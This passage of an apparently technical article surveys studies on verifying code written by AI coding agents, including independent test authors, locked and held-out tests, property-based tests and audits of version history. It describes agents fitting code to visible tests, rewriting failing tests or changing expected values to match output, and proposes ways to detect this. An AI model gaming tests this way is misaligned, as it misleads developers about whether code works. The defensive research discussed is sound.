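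No agent managed this on more than 63% of the 291 tasks. When the version they saw broke the requirement, the agents' success rates fell by 19 to 31 percentage points. They also wrote many checks that were too narrow, fitted to the version they had seen.

Writing tests first has less support on its own. In Luu's Zstd trials with GPT-5.6 Sol, agents told to use test-driven development had a failing test before writing much code in 67 of 160 runs, compared with none of the 160 runs without testing instructions. The agents told to use it wrote twice as many tests but got worse results. Their tests of a feature that splits data into four streams often used four identical streams, so those tests couldn't detect a mix-up between streams.

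In a comment on Luu's post, Yossi Kreinin suggested that people who write tests first know less about which cases will be hard. The same applies to a tester who never sees the finished code.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) compared several kinds of independence in one experiment. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services from written specifications and wrote its own tests. Other sessions then wrote more tests. Sion and April measured each set of tests on 46 faults, each a small change to a correct version of a service.

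| Author of the tests | What the author saw | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| The builder | Specification and its own code | 85.1% |
| Same model, new session | Specification only | 90.6% |
| Same model, new session | Specification and code | 93.7% |
| Same model, new session | Specification first, code later | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5, new session | Specification first, code later | 85.1% |

In the preregistered comparison, the new session that saw the specification first did better than the builder on 11 faults and worse on one, with no difference on the other 34. Using another company's model did not help. GPT-5.5 did worse than the Claude tester on 13 faults and better on none. But this was only one pair of models, and GPT-5.5 used little more than half as many tokens, so the result doesn't show that a different model never helps.

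In the table, testers who saw the code from the start did slightly better than those who never saw it. This doesn't refute the case for hiding the code, since copying expected values from code does no harm when the code is correct, as every program the builder wrote in this experiment was. The new sessions helped because they tested cases that the builder's own tests had missed. For example, a label that prevents duplicate payments had to belong to the user, not to one login session. The builder wrote this correctly but never tested it.

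In Sion and April's order of work, the tester writes tests from the specification, then reads the code and adds more without changing the earlier ones. The tester can't copy a fault from the code into the first tests, and can still aim the later ones at the code's difficult parts.

### Why two models can share a mistake

Independent authors still make some of the same mistakes. Sion and April cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which separately developed versions of a program tended to fail on the same inputs. Two LLMs may also have learned from much of the same text, and they read the same specification.

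Suppose the shop's rule is "free delivery over €50", and the owner means to include orders of exactly €50. Two models, or two people, could easily both charge for delivery at €50. Asking the owner would help much more than adding a third model.

Hiding the code can make such questions easier to notice. Sion and April deliberately left some points open in one specification, such as whether an empty payment label is valid. Claude testers who started from the specification alone asked about this in eight of ten runs. The builder and the testers who saw the code from the start never asked, perhaps because the code already contained an answer. GPT-5.5 also started from the specification but never asked.

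A separate test author also loses independence if the builder decides which tests to keep. Sion and April therefore recommend that the builder not start, configure or stop the tester, and that the tester's success not depend on the builder's.

### Which patterns each method catches

| Method | Catches or prevents | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tests from the specification, in a new session | Expected values and formulas copied from the code | Misread specifications, vacuous tests |
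| Locked tests | Tests that the builder changes or deletes after a failure | Code fitted to the tests, values that were wrong from the start |
| Held-out tests | Code fitted to the visible tests | Wrong values in the held-out tests |
| Comparison with a second implementation | Fault-enforcing tests, where the two versions disagree | Mistakes that both versions share |
| Properties | Faults on inputs that nobody chose by hand | Faults that do not break the property |

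None of these methods reliably detects a test that cannot fail, so developers still need to run the tests on broken code.

To write a specification-only test, the tester needs the description and the names and inputs of the functions. The new session must not contain the code, its output, the builder's tests or the builder's account of the work, since any of these could reveal what the program does. *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts* (2026) applies the same precaution to real faults. Its agent writes tests without seeing the fault, the description of the change or the fix, and the researchers then run those tests on the faulty version.

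Locking tests and holding them out solve different problems. The builder can read a locked test but can't change it, while it can't read a held-out test at all. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) describes a system that uses both. The system makes the visible tests read-only before the builder starts, stores the hidden tests where the builder can't access them, and runs the hidden tests in a separate environment after the builder has finished.

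Sion and April measure fitting to visible tests with

Δ = P(program passes the visible tests) − P(program passes the held-out tests)

If 95 of 100 programs pass the visible tests but 70 pass the held-out ones, Δ is 25 percentage points. A gap can also mean that the held-out tests are too narrow. In Sion and April's pilot on 20 small tasks, only one program failed the held-out tests, and it failed because they required something the specification did not.

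Held-out tests lose some of their value each time the builder learns about a failure. In Sion and April's experiment, the builder received the failing input, the program's behaviour and the requirement it violated, but not the test's code. With that information, the builder could either repair the fault or add a special case for that input.

A second implementation lets a developer check many inputs without working out each answer. If one version of the shop's `total` uses `goods <= 50` and another uses `goods < 50`, and both are run on every whole number from 0 to 100, they disagree only at 50. The developer still has to look up the rule for €50 to find out which version is right.

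### A worked property

A property is a statement that must hold for every valid input. In property-based testing, a tool generates many inputs and checks the property on each.

For `StringUtils.equals`, one property that follows from Apache's description is that moving a text from a String into a StringBuilder should not change the result. In Java, with `randomText()` returning three random letters, a test of this is:

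```java
for (int i = 0; i < 1000; i++) {
    String a = randomText();
    String b = random.nextBoolean() ? a : randomText();

    boolean plain = StringUtils.equals(a, b);
    boolean mixed = StringUtils.equals(a, new StringBuilder(b));
    assertEquals(plain, mixed);
}
```

When `a` and `b` are both "abc", the faulty version returns true for the two Strings and false for the mixed pair, so the test fails without anyone having to write down an expected answer for "abc".

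The choice of inputs matters as much as the property. The second line of the loop makes the texts equal about half the time. Without it, two random three-letter texts would match, on average, once in 26³ = 17,576 pairs. The chance of any match in 1,000 pairs would be less than 6%, and pairs that didn't match would return false both times.

Luu saw a similar problem in agents' tests. Zstd reads some data in the reverse of the order it was written, and many agents got this wrong. One agent identified the risk, worked out the result independently and audited its code, but its test data was the same forwards and backwards, so the test passed despite the bug.

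The property must also be one that the fault breaks. Swapping the two inputs should never change the result of `equals`, but the faulty version returns false for a String and a StringBuilder in either order, so it passes a test of that property. A function that always returns true would pass both tests, so a developer should add a few ordinary examples with known answers.

An author can also get a property wrong. Under the shop's rule, an order of €48 costs €53 with delivery, and an order of €50 costs €50. A test that a larger order never costs less in total sounds reasonable, but it would reject the correct code.

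Even so, properties have exposed faults in widely used software. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues) describes an agent that infers properties and tests them. The agent found faults in the Python libraries NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, and developers have corrected several of them. The researchers checked the findings extensively by hand before reporting them, which would have removed failures caused by wrong properties.

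### Finding changed expected values in the version history

If nobody locked the tests, a developer can still look for expected values that an agent changed to match the output. Version control systems such as Git store successive versions of each file. For the shop, the history might contain this change:

```diff
- assert total(50) == 50
+ assert total(50) == 55
```

The developer can check it as follows:

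1. List every change to an assertion in which the input stayed the same but the expected value did not.
2. Find the test run just before the change. An error such as `assert 55 == 50` shows that the new value matches the program's output.
3. Check whether the specification changed at the same time. If the shop had just changed its delivery rule, 55 might be right.
4. If it did not, compare both values with the specification and run the old assertion on the finished code.

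A reviewer who looks only at the final files would miss this. The version history may not show it either if the agent saves its work only once, at the end. Saving a version before every test run or keeping the agent's full log solves the problem.

In *AI Coding Agent Says the Test Was Wrong. Is It Right?*, Zilberfeld (2026) reports that on seven occasions during one build, an agent declared a test wrong and rewrote it. Zilberfeld, who doesn't usually read the logs, had asked Claude to search them for such cases. At least one of the tests was defective. It was supposed to reproduce a race condition between two operations but never made them compete. A changed test is therefore worth investigating, but it doesn't prove that the agent did something wrong.

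### Evidence from trials

Two studies examined whether LLMs can supply correct expected values without seeing the code. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (July 2026), Ma and Eisty wrote plain-language requirements for ten real faults from the Lang library in Defects4J. Five older open-weight models then wrote Java code to produce the expected values. The values from the best model, DeepSeek-V3, matched the researchers' own reading of the requirement in 88.9% of cases and the program's output in 85.9%. Three other models also matched the requirement more often, while Gemma-3n matched the program slightly more often.

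These differences are small partly because the researchers' answers matched the program's in 95.8% of cases, leaving few where a model could follow only one of them. The researchers also wrote the requirements after studying the corrections, so each requirement described the behaviour that had been wrong, which ordinary requirements rarely do. Ma and Eisty present the work as a pilot.

In September 2026, *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* reported less encouraging results. The researchers took tests whose inputs already made faulty and correct programs behave differently, removed the assertions, and had LLMs write new ones from the task description without seeing the code. Fault detection rose by about 6.6 percentage points on average. In the best case, GPT-5-mini on the BigCodeBench tasks, it rose from 1.0% to 28.6%.

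The original tests in that best case triggered about 77% of the faults. For most of the faults the model missed, it therefore had an input that triggered the fault but did not write an assertion that exposed it. The models were inexpensive, and the researchers had deliberately chosen faults that were hard to find.

One result also raises doubts about the measurements. Detection improved only for sets of tests chosen by mutation score, and didn't change for sets chosen by coverage. The study's explanation for the lack of change is that new assertions leave the inputs the same, but this was also true of the sets that improved.

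Luu tested whether naming a technique is enough to make an agent use it well. The trials used GPT-5.6 Sol and covered 26 sets of instructions and four longer guides, each run 80 times at each of two effort levels. Agents without testing instructions did better than average. Agents told to use QuickCheck, a property-based testing library, checked only one property in 63 of 160 runs. Luu's own guide told agents to derive risky results again in a new session, but they almost never did.

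Luu reports in *Test and verification technique effectiveness with GPT-6 Astra* that the newer model used the techniques better. It generated structured inputs that exposed real faults, and its property-based tests worked as intended with some libraries. But nearly every approach now succeeded almost every time on Zstd, so Luu moved to a harder task, rebuilding the document converter Pandoc.

Many techniques did better than the default there, but test-driven development again did worse. Each technique had only 25 runs, so Luu warns against reading much into the differences and says the default runs may have been unlucky.

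*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, first released in February 2026) changed how often agents wrote tests by changing their instructions. It compared each model's usual instructions with new ones on the 500 repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | New instruction | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
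| GPT-5.2 | Write new test files | 359 | 359 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write new test files | 371 | 366 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no new test files | 317 | 304 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no new test files | 300 | 291 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, but Chen and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the instructions had no effect. For Kimi, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. Agents told not to write test files could still run the project's existing tests.

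This study provides little evidence about the value of independent tests, because the agents wrote their own tests while repairing the code. Their test files contained more statements that print a value than assertions that check one. On the tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 20 print statements and five assertions.

### When the specification is incomplete

One objection to specification-only tests is that specifications leave things out. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* by giving agents written requirements from eight open-source projects and hiding the code that met them. For the combination of agent and model with the highest pass rate, 82.8% of the tests passed on the real code, but only 33.8% both passed and killed every mutant that the developers' own test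 killed.

That is a strict standard, since the same system's passing tests killed 91% of those mutants on average. But for 90% to 99% of the passing tests that fell short, the requirement had not fully described the starting conditions or the expected result. In one project, requirements named a few fields of a server's response, while the developers' tests compared the whole response. After a researcher stated in the requirements that the whole response should be compared, 14 of 17 tests met the standard, up from 2.

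This shows that the missing information can come from a clearer requirement instead of the code under test, though the researcher knew what to add from the developers' tests, and a customer might not have supplied the same detail. In 120 of the 200 cases the researchers examined, this information was also available elsewhere in the project, for example in stored test data. A tester can use such material without reading the function under test. If the answer isn't there either, the tester should ask the owner.

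### When an early test is wrong

Tests written before the code can also have wrong expected values. *REAgent* (2026) describes a system that writes tests from structured requirements while repairing software. Its tests were correct in 23% to 46% of cases, compared with 13% for a simpler method. *REAgent* still reports that imperfect tests improved repairs. A test can help guide a repair even if it isn't reliable enough to decide whether a program is acceptable.

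Even a low error rate causes trouble if one failing test can block a release. In Sion and April's study, only 0.7% to 2.3% of the testers' tests had wrong expected values. But the most thorough Claude testers would have blocked a correct program in eight of 15 runs, even after the researchers corrected a defect in their own software for running the tests.

Some wrong tests can be detected before anyone writes code. In *SpecGuard* (2026), one agent turns the task description into an executable specification without seeing the tests, and another translates the tests into the same formal language. The system then tries to prove that any program that follows the specification must fail a test. Such a proof shows that the specification and the tests conflict, but not which is wrong, since the first agent may have misread the description. A person can decide which to fix before whoever writes the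 code has a failing test to work around.

### When a locked test needs correcting

A lock only has to stop the builder from changing a test. If the builder thinks a locked test is wrong, it can leave the test failing and explain its objection, rather than make a correct program wrong to pass it. Someone else can then compare the test with the specification and, as with any other justified revision, record any correction as a separate change and run all the tests again.

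In one run of Sion and April's experiment, the builder received several test failures and left its program unchanged, replying that the test software had called the functions without their arguments. The builder was right, and its objection led the researchers to a defect that had made 282 valid tests look wrong.
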